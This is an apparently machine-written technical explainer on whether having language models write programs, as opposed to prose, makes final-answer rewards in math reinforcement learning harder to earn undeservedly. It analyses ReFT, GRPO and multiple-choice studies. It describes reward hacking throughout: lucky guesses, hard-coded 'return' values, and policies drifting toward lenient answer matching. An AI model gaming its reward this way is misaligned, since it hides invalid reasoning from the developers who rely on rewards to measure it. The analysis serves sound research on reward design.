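# Program-based and natural-language reasoning as protection against inaccurate rewards in mathematical reinforcement learning

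## Final-answer rewards and two ways of writing a solution

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts. In mathematics, a language model writes several solutions to a problem, an automatic checker compares each final answer with the known answer, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to write solutions like the ones that passed. Nobody checks the reasoning, which keeps the method inexpensive, but a solution that reaches the right answer by luck, through bad reasoning, gets the same reward as a good one.

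One suggested protection against inaccurate rewards is to have the model write its solution as a program and take the answer from running it, so that the answer has to follow from the written steps. The claim that this helps comes from a footnote in *ReFT* (Luong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which states that program solutions are less likely to suffer from the problem because programs are more rigorous than natural language.

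### The training loop

Researchers call the model being trained the policy because they treat it as a probability distribution over texts. Given a problem and the text so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches the model to imitate worked solutions. In most of their experiments, Luong and colleagues ran this warm-up for two passes over the data, which was enough for the model to produce sensible attempts, and then switched to reinforcement learning on the same problems.

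From that point, training no longer uses the worked solutions. The algorithm draws a problem and its reference answer, and the policy samples a trace, meaning the written reasoning that a model produces before or as its answer (many papers say "chain of thought", or CoT). A short routine extracts the final answer from the trace and compares it with the reference. In the ByteDance experiments, a match received a reward of 1 and a trace with no extractable answer received 0. On datasets with purely numeric answers, a wrong number could receive 0.1, so that the model has something to learn from when it rarely succeeds. The algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters slightly and repeats the loop.

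Final-answer rewards constrain the model less than SFT, which trains it towards one fixed text. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) points out that a sampled solution can differ from the demonstration token by token and still be correct. That freedom makes the method attractive, but it also allows solutions with bad reasoning to earn the reward.

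Two algorithms are in common use for the update. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the one in the ByteDance experiments, trains a value model alongside the policy to predict the final reward from a half-finished trace. It raises the probability of tokens where the outcome beat the prediction, and it clips each update so that the policy does not move far in one go. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the value model. It samples a group of G traces for the same problem and scores each one against the group:

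$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here r_i is the reward of trace i, while μ and σ are the mean and the standard deviation of the G rewards in the group. The result, A_i, is the trace's "advantage" and sets how hard the update pushes. Every token in the trace gets the same A_i. Suppose the policy writes 16 traces, the group size in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and four of them reach the reference answer. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so every token in the four passing traces gets an advantage of about +1.73, and every token in the other twelve gets about −0.58. If one of the four got there by a bad step, the bad step gets +1.73 too. If that trace was the only one of the 16 to pass, its advantage rises to about +3.87. So a lucky trace gets its strongest push on the problems that the model solves least often. (Some later variants drop the division by the standard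 deviation, which shrinks this effect a lot.)

PPO spreads credit less evenly because the value model's predictions change from token to token. But the value model learns from the same final-answer rewards, so it has no separate signal for distinguishing a valid step from an invalid one that tends to come before the right answer.

This set-up is generally called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, credits *DeepSeek-R1* with popularising RLVR and notes that it now underpins most open reasoning models. For the first model in *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek's researchers checked mathematical answers by rule. They rewarded the model for placing its reasoning between the right tags but did not constrain what the reasoning said. They avoided learned reward models because they had seen policies exploit them in large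 training runs. Traces could be up to 32,768 tokens long at first and twice that later, and the accuracy reward for a whole trace depended only on whether its final answer was right.

### The same problem in prose and in Python

Luong and colleagues illustrate the two formats with a problem about a babysitter who earns 12 dollars an hour and works for 50 minutes. The natural-language trace (N-CoT in their paper) converts 50 minutes to 50/60 = 5/6 of an hour, multiplies 12 by 5/6 to get 10, and closes by stating that the answer is 10. The program trace (P-CoT) does the same thing as a Python function. With shorter variable names, and without a docstring that repeats the question, it looks like this:

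```python
def solution():
    rate = 12
    minutes = 50
    hours = minutes / 60
    return rate * hours
```

The two versions use the same steps but produce the 10 differently. In the prose version, the model samples the digits of the answer just as it samples every other token, so it could write that 12 × 5/6 = 9 and still give 10 as the answer. In the program version, the model writes only the function, which the Python interpreter then runs to return the answer. If the model had divided by 100 instead of 60, the interpreter would have returned 6, and the model could not have corrected it in a later sentence.

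Much the same group had already compared prose and program traces. In *Design of Chain-of-Thought in Math Problem Solving*, Jie, Luong and colleagues (2023) read the prose answer from a fixed closing phrase and got the program answer by running the program. To get worked solutions for SFT, they wrote a few by hand, prompted GPT-3.5-turbo for the rest, and kept those that reached the reference answer. After a few rounds, they wrote solutions to the remaining problems themselves. Most of the demonstrations had therefore been checked only for their final answers, so some bad reasoning may have been in the training data before any reinforcement learning began.

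The program format predates its use in reinforcement learning and was designed for a different problem, arithmetic errors. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, and Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, proposed it in the same month as a way to prompt existing models without training them. Models of the time often set a problem up correctly and then made mistakes in the arithmetic. Chen and colleagues noted that a model that gets each addition right 90% of the time has less than a 1% chance of getting 50 additions right in a row.

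Models solved many more problems when an interpreter did the arithmetic. Gao and colleagues made a harder benchmark by putting large numbers into grade-school problems, and the model Codex solved 61.2% of it with programs and 23.1% with prose. They also compared prose solutions to 25 problems with and without the large numbers. The reasoning was nearly identical in 16 cases, so the failures were mostly in calculation.

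Programs were originally useful because they kept good reasoning from ending in a wrong answer. Protection against lucky answers requires that bad reasoning not reach a right answer, which the original benefit does not guarantee. An interpreter will run a wrong program just as it runs a right one, a limit that the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) also stresses. An early practical problem also appeared when Chen and colleagues asked for programs without giving examples. The model sometimes wrote its reasoning in comments, which Python ignores, so they lowered the probability of the "#" character to discourage this.

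### GSM8K, SVAMP and MathQA

The ByteDance experiments used three collections of word problems. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced one of them, GSM8K, which contains about 8,500 grade-school problems, including the babysitting problem. Each problem takes two to eight steps of mostly basic arithmetic.

*Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?* (Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal, 2021) introduced SVAMP, which looks easier because its problems have one unknown and don't go above fourth-grade level. Patel et al. built it because existing solvers were getting right answers for poor reasons. When they deleted the question from each test problem and left only the story, the best solver still scored about 78% on one popular benchmark. SVAMP varies existing problems so that such shortcuts fail, for instance by keeping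 the story and changing the question.

*MathQA* (Amini, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset of about 37,000 multiple-choice problems, each with five options, drawn from a collection at the level of the GRE and GMAT admission tests. It is the messiest of the three datasets. Cobbe and colleagues cite an estimate that around 30% of the data has inconsistencies. Luong and colleagues used only part of it.

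| Dataset | Form of the answer | Training traces, prose / program | Test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | number | 7,465 / 7,356 | 1,319 |
| SVAMP | number | 3,076 / 3,043 | 1,000 |
| MathQA | one of five letters | 14,862 / 15,250 | 1,605 |

Multiple-choice questions add a step because a calculation produces a number but the checker requires a letter. Jie and colleagues put this step inside the program. In their example, which asks for someone's age, the code lists the five option values, solves the equations to get 10, and then searches the list for an option equal to that result, which gives E. If no option matches, the program returns no letter. For a similar dataset, Chen and colleagues had instead run the program and then prompted the model again to pick the closest option, so the model chose the final answer. In a prose trace, the model always writes the letter itself, and a blind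 guess is right about one time in five.

### Two ways for a reward to be wrong

An undeserved reward is full reward for a trace that reaches the reference answer by invalid reasoning. Luong and colleagues give an example from MathQA. The problem asks for the area of a rhombus with diagonals of 18 and 22 cm. The correct area is 198 square centimeters, half the product of the diagonals. The trace states this formula correctly but miscalculates the product as 344, halves it to 172, and then picks option C. None of the options is 172, but option C is 198, so the trace earns a reward of 1. The footnote about programs accompanies this example.

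The same thing can happen on questions without answer options. A trace that subtracts 50 from 60 and concludes that the babysitter earned 10 dollars would also get full reward, as would a program whose only line was `return 60 - 50`.

An answer-check error is a mistake by the checker about whether the final answer equals the reference. The rhombus case did not involve one, since the model answered C and C was correct. The error can be a false rejection or a false acceptance. For example, Python returns 10.0 for the babysitting function, and a checker that compares character strings would not match that with "10". When Jie and colleagues verified their numeric annotations, they avoided this problem by treating numbers within 0.001 of each other as equal.

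Rule-based checkers in mathematics usually err by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report one test on MATH-500, a set of harder competition problems, in which the checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. But some checkers also accept wrong answers. One in their survey accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more.

The literature confuses answer-check errors with undeserved rewards because "false positive" can mean either. Cobbe and colleagues used the phrase for solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. Gupta and Joshi use it mainly for wrong answers that a checker accepts, but grant that the older sense applies if the reward is supposed to reflect valid reasoning. The distinction matters in practice because a perfect answer checker would remove every answer-check error but no undeserved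 rewards.

The claim about programs mainly concerns undeserved rewards. As a side effect, running code probably also changes the rate of answer-check errors, since a returned value is easier to extract than an answer written in a sentence.

How much an undeserved reward matters depends on what the model is for. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) distinguishes final-answer error, the share of wrong answers, from trace error, which concerns mistakes in the reasoning. It advises that feedback on answers alone is enough when only the answers matter and they are easy to check, and that feedback on the steps helps when the reasoning must also be correct, as in teaching.

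Luong and colleagues did not measure how often undeserved rewards occurred in either format. To measure how much rarer they become when the model writes programs, one would take prose and code solutions that earned full reward, on the same problems and from comparable models, and count how many of each contain bad reasoning. One would also have to count the losses from using programs, such as sound solutions that earn nothing because the code crashed, or problems that cannot be written as code.

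## The argument that running the steps makes undeserved rewards rarer

Without such a count, the case for programs rests on an argument about where the final answer comes from. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, supply a useful notation for it. They split problem solving into two stages: a trace generator takes a problem x and produces a trace z, and then an executor takes x and z and produces an answer y. With a prose trace, the language model does both jobs. It writes z and then samples the answer from its own distribution π:

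$$y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, z)$$

With a program trace, the interpreter is the executor, and all the probability falls on a single value:

$$P(y \mid x, z) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y = \text{Exec}(z) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

(Tong and colleagues write Exec(x, z), but in a word problem the program already contains the numbers, so x can drop out.)

Under the first formula, any answer can follow any trace. A trained model will usually write the answer that its steps lead to, but other answers still have some probability. The answer is also conditioned on the question, so the model can answer from the question and ignore its own steps. Under the second formula, the finished program determines the answer, so a bad program can earn full reward only if it happens to compute the reference answer.

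### Five routes to an undeserved reward

Bad reasoning can produce a right answer in at least five ways. Most of the examples below use the babysitting problem, in which 50 minutes of work at 12 dollars an hour earns 10 dollars.

| Route | Example | Effect of running a program |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unconnected to the steps | The trace works out 12 × 5/6 = 9, then answers 10 | Closes it |
| Guess among few options | The trace reaches a value that is not on the list and picks a letter anyway | Closes it if the program must match an option exactly |
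| Errors that cancel | The trace doubles the hourly rate and halves the time | Narrows it |
| Wrong formula, right number | 60 − 50 = 10 | Leaves it open |
| Hard-coded value | `return 10` | Leaves it open |

The first route matters because final-answer rewards do not by themselves make a model use the reasoning it writes. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with RLVR on 40 tasks. To test whether the reasoning trace mattered, they cut it off after each token, forced the model to answer immediately, and compared the probability of its final answer with the probability after the full trace. If the two hardly differ anywhere along the trace, the score is low, and the model had in effect settled on its answer before it started reasoning. After training, 18 of the 40 tasks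 scored below 0.1, and on 19 tasks the score had fallen during training. On tasks where the trace mattered little, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well.

This means nothing in the training tied the answer to the derivation. Those rewards may still have been deserved, since a model can know an answer and still write a correct derivation. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) gives a clearer example. The problems required summing probabilities over unobserved variables, and after RLVR the 3-billion-parameter models often skipped the sum and just stated an answer. The ReFT models may have been less prone to this because of their warm-up, since Yu and colleagues found that a little SFT on good traces before RLVR made the reasoning matter more.

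Running a program closes this route because the answer can only come from the program's output. A model that has already settled on 10 must still write code that returns 10. The shortest such code is `return 10`, so closing the first route creates some incentive to use the last one, hard-coding the answer.

Execution also prevents arithmetic slips from cancelling each other out, because an interpreter doesn't make them. Two misreadings of the question can still cancel out, in either Python or prose. For example, misreading the pay as 24 dollars an hour and the time as 25 minutes still gives the correct answer of 10 dollars.

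The interpreter can't rule out a wrong formula for a more basic reason: it runs the program without access to the question. *Logic-LM* (2023), which has a language model translate logic problems for a symbolic solver, states that the reasoning is faithful as long as the problem is formulated correctly. The language model still writes that formulation.

Most wrong formulas do give wrong numbers, though. In a case study from Luong and colleagues, Sam and Harry split 100 feet of fence and Harry gets 60 feet more, so Sam gets (100 − 60)/2 = 20. A program from early in training computed 100/2 − 60 instead and returned −10. Since a length can't be negative, a model that made the same mistake in prose could have changed the answer to 20 without repairing the step, whereas the program could only return what its formula computed. How often a wrong formula gives the right number is an empirical question,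 and older work on learning programs from answers struggled with such spurious programs.

### The rhombus problem, step by step

The rhombus problem from MathQA shows that execution can help in two ways. The options were A) 277, B) 266, C) 198, D) 288 and E) 212. The prose trace used the right formula but made an error multiplying the diagonals, 18 and 22, so it got 172 and still answered C.

If the same formula is written as a program, `return 18 * 22 / 2`, the interpreter returns 198. This program also earns full reward, but now the reward is deserved. In the example that the ReFT footnote accompanies, the program format would therefore have removed the bad step rather than withheld a reward from bad reasoning.

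To see execution withhold a reward, suppose that the program had used some wrong formula and arrived at 172. What happens next depends on the few lines that turn a number into a letter. With the rhombus options filled in, the loop from Jie and colleagues looks like this:

```python
options = [277, 266, 198, 288, 212]
correct_option = None
for i, option in enumerate(options):
    if math.fabs(option - area) < 1e-4:
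        correct_option = chr(ord('A') + i)
        break
return correct_option
```

If an option lies within 0.0001 of the computed area, the loop converts that option's position to a letter. An area of 198 gives C. An area of 172 matches no option, so `correct_option` keeps its initial value, `None`, and the trace receives no reward.

A programmer could just as well have asked for the nearest option:

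```python
nearest = min(options, key=lambda v: abs(v - area))
return chr(ord('A') + options.index(nearest))
```

Now 172 is 26 away from 198 and 40 away from the next candidate, 212, so the program returns C and earns full reward. The rhombus is an especially bad case because the right answer is also the smallest option, so every result below 205 becomes C. That includes 40, which comes from adding the diagonals, and even an area of zero. The code still runs faithfully every time, but that no longer protects against undeserved rewards.

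Chen and colleagues used nearest matching in *Cascaded Information Disclosure for Generalized Evaluation of Problem Solving Capabilities* (2025). They told a judging model to choose the option with the smallest numerical difference and forbade it to reply that none fits. Leniency is useful because test writers round, so a sound program that returns 56.85 fails an exact match against an option of 56.9. When the match determines a reward, however, the same leniency also gives credit for wrong values.

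The policy also writes the matching code, which is part of the trace. The SFT demonstrations teach an exact-matching loop, but a final-answer reward doesn't require the policy to keep using it. A program that returns `None` never gets a reward, while one that picks the nearest option will sometimes be right. Training would therefore probably push the policy towards nearest matching, unless the loop is outside its control.

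Before any reinforcement learning, exact matching greatly affected how often models chose a letter. Jie and colleagues sampled solutions to MathQA problems from models that had received only SFT, with the programs written in Wolfram Language. Between 33% and 35% of the program traces returned no option, compared with 0.5% of prose traces from the smaller model and 2.3% from the larger one. Crashes probably explain little of the gap, since at least 94% of the same models' Wolfram programs ran properly on GSM8K. Jie and colleagues attribute the gap to models' tendency, when writing in prose, to choose a letter whether or not the reasoning supports it.

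They also looked at how prose did on the questions where programs came up empty. They took a majority vote over each question's prose traces and grouped the questions by how many of the sampled programs had returned no option:

| Share of a question's programs with no option | Prose accuracy, 6.7B model | Prose accuracy, 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 73.9% | 81.2% |
| 80–100% | 35.7% | 46.3% |

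Prose accuracy drops by more than a third but stays well above the 20% expected from blind guessing. Some of those right answers surely came from sound reasoning, so the table shows where to look for lucky answers but not how often they occur. Annotation errors in MathQA also make the comparison less reliable. When no option equals the correct result, a sound program returns nothing, while a prose trace can still end with the letter in the answer key. Part of the drop therefore reflects sound work that went unrewarded.

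Removing the answer options is a simpler fix that would also have caught the rhombus trace. Its answer would then have been 172, which can be marked wrong without running any code. Luong and colleagues also ran experiments on an existing version of MathQA that removes the options and asks for the number. On that version, programs offer a narrower protection compared with prose, which is to prevent a trace from deriving 172 and then giving 198 as its answer.

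### How many rewarded traces are invalid

The argument so far says which lucky answers should become rarer. How much that matters depends on two quantities. Let p be the probability that the policy's trace for a given problem contains valid reasoning. Let g be the lucky-answer rate, the probability that a trace with invalid reasoning still yields the reference answer. Assume for now that valid reasoning always gets its reward. Then a fraction p of all traces is valid and rewarded, a fraction (1 − p)g is invalid and rewarded, and the invalid share of the rewarded traces is

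$$\frac{(1-p)\,g}{p + (1-p)\,g}$$

Suppose 40% of traces are valid (p = 0.4) and 20% of invalid traces reach the correct answer by chance (g = 0.2), the rate for blind guessing among five options. Out of 100 traces, 40 are valid, and 12 of the other 60 are rewarded anyway. So 12 of the 52 rewarded traces are invalid, or 23%. If programs lowered g to 0.02, 1.2 of 41.2 rewarded traces would be invalid, or 3%. The 0.02 is an illustrative value, not a measured one.

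| | g = 0.2 | g = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 (hard problem) | 64% | 15% |
| p = 0.4 | 23% | 3% |
| p = 0.8 (easy problem) | 5% | 0.5% |

On hard problems, most of the passing traces that the policy learns from can be ones that passed by luck. GRPO also reinforces each passing trace most strongly on these problems.

Switching to programs may change p as well as g. It could raise p by removing arithmetic slips, as in the rhombus problem, or lower it if the model writes code badly. Only a large drop in p would undo the benefit of a lower g. If p starts at 0.4 and g at 0.2, and g falls tenfold, the invalid share still shrinks unless p falls to about 0.06.

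Comparing g across formats is difficult because programs and prose fail in different ways. Programs eliminate arithmetic slips, so their invalid traces mostly contain wrong formulas and misreadings. These errors may produce the right number more or less often than slips do, so g could be higher or lower for programs than for prose.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the two quantities under other names. Its β is g, and it adds α, the probability that valid reasoning leads to the right answer. A program that crashes or misses a rounded option lowers α. Replacing p with pα in the denominator of the share accounts for this, but the correction is small. With α = 0.9, the 3% becomes 3.2%. Crashes take away rewards that the policy deserved, but they hardly change the share of the remaining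 rewards that is undeserved.

Wen and colleagues use these quantities to argue that undeserved rewards are less dangerous than they look. For a large group of traces, the average GRPO advantages come out as

$$\text{valid: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-g)}{\sigma} \qquad \text{invalid: } \frac{-p\,(\alpha-g)}{\sigma}$$

where σ is again the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as α is greater than g, valid reasoning gains on average and invalid reasoning loses. The condition is mild, and the causal-reasoning experiments fit it: errors in the derivation went along closely with wrong final answers. In the running example with α = 1, the distance between the two averages is 1.6 when g = 0.2 and 2.0 when g = 0.02. So a tenfold cut in g, which takes the invalid share from 23% to 3%, strengthens the average push towards valid reasoning by only about a quarter.

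That result uses a single g for all invalid traces, but a policy learns particular habits. Training reinforces a habit, on average, whenever its success rate is above the mean reward for the problem, even if the habit never involves valid reasoning. For example, a policy might get a five-option question right only 10% of the time because most of its traces stick to wrong calculations that match no option. Picking a letter at random succeeds 20% of the time, so training would reinforce guessing on that question.

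### What the lucky-answer rate is made of in multiple-choice questions

Blind guessing is only part of g. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, split it in two for a question with n options:

$$g = (1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

Here λ is the weight of random guessing, and s is the model's systematic preference for the right option despite flawed reasoning. This preference can arise when the wrong options, called distractors, are implausible. Adding options lowers the second term, and writing better distractors lowers s.

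Unlike the ReFT paper, this study measured undeserved rewards directly. Guo and colleagues sampled responses from Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, judged whether each answer and its reasoning were correct, and people verified the judgments. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style benchmark, increasing the answer options from two to ten cut the rate of undeserved rewards from 24.1% to 9.5%. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, better distractors cut it from 26.0% to 11.0%. The samples were small, with 400 and 200 annotated pairs of responses.

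By the paper's definition, these rates correspond to (1 − p)g, so g itself is higher. If half of the traces on the ten-option questions were invalid, g would be 0.19, nearly twice the rate for blind guessing. Going from two options to ten also makes a blind guess five times less likely to succeed, but undeserved rewards fell only by a factor of two and a half. Both comparisons suggest that systematic preference produces many of the undeserved rewards. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a report on training a medical model with GRPO, likewise describes how the model could reach the correct letter through a completely illogical chain of reasoning.

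To isolate the effect of distractors, Guo and colleagues cut MMLU-Pro questions down to two options, the right answer and one distractor. They sampled eight answers per question and ranked the distractors by how often each one appeared among the wrong answers. Then they trained models on different versions of the questions and tested the models on questions with ten options. For the rows with the weakest and strongest distractors, they ranked the distractors using each model's own answers.

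| Training questions | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Two options, weakest distractor | 49.36% | 39.87% |
| Two options, random distractor | 52.44% | 46.66% |
| Two options, strongest distractor | 53.22% | 46.98% |
| Ten options | 58.61% | 50.07% |

A blind guess is right half the time in each of the first three rows, so the differences between them come from the distractors. Qwen2-7B scored almost seven points lower after training on the weakest distractors than after training on random ones. In the runs with the weakest distractors, responses grew shorter, and the models soon got many questions right on every attempt.

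Ten-option training's lead comes partly from matching the format of the test, so its lower rate of lucky answers doesn't explain all of it. On two-option tests, Llama-3.1-8B scored higher after two-option training (80.27%) than after ten-option training (76.98%).

Guo and colleagues then built a procedure that improves distractors automatically. Over seven rounds, a model proposes new wrong options and the procedure keeps those that the policy chooses. Average accuracy on five medical test sets rose from 40.89% with the original questions to 42.62% for Qwen2-7B, and from 49.45% to 51.90% for Llama-3.1-8B. Deleting the options and asking for short answers gave only 40.83% and 50.46%, although it should suppress lucky guesses even more. Four of the five test sets were multiple-choice, which favours training that keeps the options. Even so, good distractors seem to help beyond keeping g low,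 by drawing out mistakes that the policy can then learn to avoid.

None of these experiments used program traces, but their formula helps show what a program changes on a numeric question. If the program really computes its answer and that answer must match exactly, neither random guessing nor a preference for the most plausible-looking option can contribute to g. The only remaining contribution is the chance that a wrong calculation produces the right number.

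### What the argument assumes

Something other than the model has to run the code. If the model works out the output of its own program, the executor is π again, and every route to an undeserved reward is available again. Tong and colleagues compared running code with having a model work out its output, using the same code for both, on 40 algorithmic tasks with six models. In 1.61% of cases, the model gave the right answer but running the code did not. Running the code gave a wrong answer or none in about 51% of cases, so the model answered correctly in roughly 3% of those. They note that the model may have done so by ignoring the code and answering from the question.

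That 3% somewhat weakens the case for programs. When answers are hard to guess, answers unconnected to the steps seem to be rare even without an interpreter, so execution has fewer of them to prevent. But the 3% comes from prompted models, which were not being rewarded for lucky answers. A policy in training makes thousands of attempts, and rewarding those that succeed while ignoring their own steps can make such attempts more common.

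The reasoning also has to be in the code. A model can think the problem through in prose, or not at all, and then submit `return 198`. The interpreter returns 198 and the equation y = Exec(z) holds, but running the program has checked nothing. Models in some recent training runs have learned to do this.

Finally, running the program makes undeserved rewards rarer only if its output has many possible values. Asked whether 439 is prime, a program that only tests whether the number is odd returns `True`, which is correct, and earns full reward. On yes-or-no questions, a bad program can be right about half the time, and executing it doesn't help. Luong and colleagues note that a policy can easily exploit their own reward, too, when the set of final answers is small. MathQA has only five answer letters, but exact matching avoids the problem by requiring the program to produce an option's number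 before it receives a letter. GSM8K's answers are numeric, but many are small whole numbers, and a wrong formula like 60 − 50 is more likely to match a small whole number than to match 198.

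## The ReFT experiments on MathQA, GSM8K and SVAMP

The footnote about programs accompanies a disappointing result in the paper that introduced Reinforced Fine-Tuning (ReFT), a short SFT warm-up followed by PPO. Luong and colleagues posted the paper in January 2024 and presented it that August at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They compared ReFT with SFT alone on two models, three datasets and both trace formats. ReFT clearly did better in eleven of the twelve comparisons. In the other, the model Galactica wrote prose solutions to multiple-choice MathQA questions, and ReFT gained only 0.06 points, which Luong and colleagues attributed to undeserved rewards.

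### Models and training settings

Meta trained Galactica-6.7B on scientific text and code, and made CodeLLAMA-7B by training Llama 2 further on code. Both are long obsolete, and newer models had overtaken them even before the conference. Luong and colleagues list DeepSeekMath, a model of similar size, at 88.2% on GSM8K with prose reasoning and 86.7% with programs. Their own best model got 75.28% with programs when it answered each question once.

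The SFT baseline ran for 40 epochs (passes over the training data), and its reported score comes from the best checkpoint. The ReFT runs had 300 epochs of reinforcement learning after the warm-up. Removing the partial reward of 0.1 for numeric but wrong answers lowered CodeLLAMA's program score on GSM8K slightly, from 75.28% to 74.40%.

The algorithm also subtracted a penalty for moving away from the initial model:

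$$r_{\text{total}} = r - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_0)$$

Here π is the current policy and π₀ is the policy at the start of reinforcement learning. The KL divergence measures how much their token probabilities differ, and the coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes that difference. Some penalty was necessary, since CodeLLAMA's accuracy with GSM8K programs fell to zero when β was zero. Luong and colleagues set β to 0.01 for programs and 0.05 for natural-language reasoning.

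### Gains over supervised fine-tuning

| Dataset | Model | Prose, SFT → ReFT | Gain | Programs, SFT → ReFT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathQA, five options | Galactica | 58.07 → 58.13 | 0.06 | 64.61 → 70.47 | 5.86 |
| | CodeLLAMA | 56.01 → 60.13 | 4.12 | 64.79 → 71.83 | 7.04 |
| MathQA, no options | Galactica | 40.08 → 45.23 | 5.15 | not reported | |
| | CodeLLAMA | 37.32 → 42.24 | 4.92 | not reported | |
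| GSM8K | Galactica | 42.68 → 48.14 | 5.46 | 58.83 → 68.91 | 10.08 |
| | CodeLLAMA | 43.59 → 53.30 | 9.71 | 63.68 → 75.28 | 11.60 |
| SVAMP | Galactica | 54.50 → 61.40 | 6.90 | 70.09 → 74.09 | 4.00 |
| | CodeLLAMA | 58.09 → 64.50 | 6.41 | 75.40 → 79.19 | 3.79 |

Galactica's natural-language reasoning gained only 0.06 points on multiple-choice MathQA, which looks like a sign of trouble. It gained between five and seven points everywhere else, including on MathQA without the answer options, so the options are the most likely cause.

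The effect was much smaller for CodeLLAMA, whose prose gain rose from 4.12 to 4.92 points when the options were removed. With 1,605 test problems, each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points from sampling alone, so this 0.8-point difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence that undeserved rewards harmed training therefore comes mostly from one model, and Luong and colleagues report only one score per setting, without the variation across repeated runs.

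### What the footnote claims

Luong and colleagues call the problem reward hacking and illustrate it with the rhombus trace. The footnote says only that programs are "less likely to suffer" from it because they are more rigorous. It opens with "We found", so they presumably saw fewer such traces among the programs. But they didn't measure how often either format earned undeserved reward, and they don't state how many rewarded traces they read. The paper therefore doesn't show how much programs help. They could have cut the rate from, say, 30% to 25%, or from 30% to 1%.

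The scores are therefore only indirect evidence. If undeserved rewards limit prose's gains on multiple-choice questions and programs mostly avoid such rewards, programs should gain more than prose when there are options, and they did. Their lead should also shrink on datasets without options, but on GSM8K it was only about one point smaller for each model, which could easily be chance. Galactica's programs gained 5.80 points more than its prose on MathQA and 4.62 more on GSM8K. For CodeLLAMA, the leads were 2.92 and 1.89 points.

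On SVAMP, which also has no options, programs gained less than prose. With SVAMP as the yardstick, the MathQA lead looks much more special. However, programs had less room to improve on SVAMP because they already solved 70% to 75% of it after SFT. Counting the share of errors that reinforcement learning removed partly corrects for this:

| Share of SFT errors removed | Galactica, prose / programs | CodeLLAMA, prose / programs |
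|---|---|---|
| MathQA, five options | 0% / 17% | 9% / 20% |
| GSM8K | 10% / 24% | 17% / 32% |
| SVAMP | 15% / 13% | 15% / 15% |

By this measure the two formats roughly tie on SVAMP, and programs lead by about as much on GSM8K as on MathQA. So the MathQA gap can't be credited to cleaner rewards alone. (GSM8K isn't a perfect control, since bad reasoning can land on a small whole number too, but it should do so less often than it lands on one of five letters.)

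Arithmetic probably explains some of the programs' lead on GSM8K. In *Parrot*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to classify the errors that SFT models made on MathQA. About half of the wrong prose traces failed through miscalculation, 578 of them from LLaMA2 and 699 from CodeLLAMA. In programs, the main problem was faulty reasoning, and about a quarter of the errors came from badly defined variables. When a prose trace has a good plan but a multiplication error, it gets little or no reward, so training discourages the plan along with the error. For programs, an interpreter does the arithmetic, so the reward depends on the plan. This also makes the reward more accurate, because good plans aren't penalized for miscalculation, but the footnote is about a different problem, bad reasoning that gets rewarded.

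### Self-training with the same answer check

Luong and colleagues also tested two simpler methods that learn from final answers. Both are relevant to the footnote, although the paper doesn't make that connection. In offline self-training, the warm-up model writes 100 traces per question, and a filter removes those with wrong answers. Up to ten distinct traces per question are then sampled at random and added to the original data for another round of SFT. A trace that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning passes this filter, just as it earns a reward in PPO. Online self-training continuously trains the model on the traces it has just written that reach the right answer. Unlike PPO, neither method learns from wrong answers or uses a KL penalty.

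| Gain over SFT on MathQA with options | Galactica, prose / programs | CodeLLAMA, prose / programs |
|---|---|---|
| Offline self-training | 2.68 / 2.43 | 3.80 / 3.74 |
| Online self-training | 1.31 / −3.37 | 0.94 / 4.06 |
| ReFT | 0.06 / 5.86 | 4.12 / 7.04 |

On multiple-choice MathQA, offline self-training improved prose and programs by almost exactly the same amount. If traces that reached the right option by luck and passed the filter had done much damage, prose should have gained less. On GSM8K, which has no options, the same method favoured programs by about two points for Galactica and three for CodeLLAMA. If guessing were the main thing holding prose back, one would expect the opposite pattern.

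One way to reconcile this with the footnote is that lucky traces only do serious harm when a model that has learned to guess goes on to train on its own new guesses. That can't happen in offline self-training, which uses a fixed collection of traces. It can happen in PPO, but also in online self-training, where programs did worse than prose on one model and better on the other. It's also possible that the gap under PPO comes from something specific to the PPO runs, such as their settings.

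### Settings that differed between prose and programs

The most obvious difference is the KL coefficient, which sets the penalty for moving away from the initial model. It was five times as large for prose as for programs. In CodeLLAMA's GSM8K program run, the divergence settled between 0 and 10. If that is the total for a whole trace, a divergence of 5 would reduce the reward by 0.05 at the program rate and by 0.25 at the prose rate, a quarter of the full reward. The models trained on prose therefore had less freedom to learn anything, good or bad.

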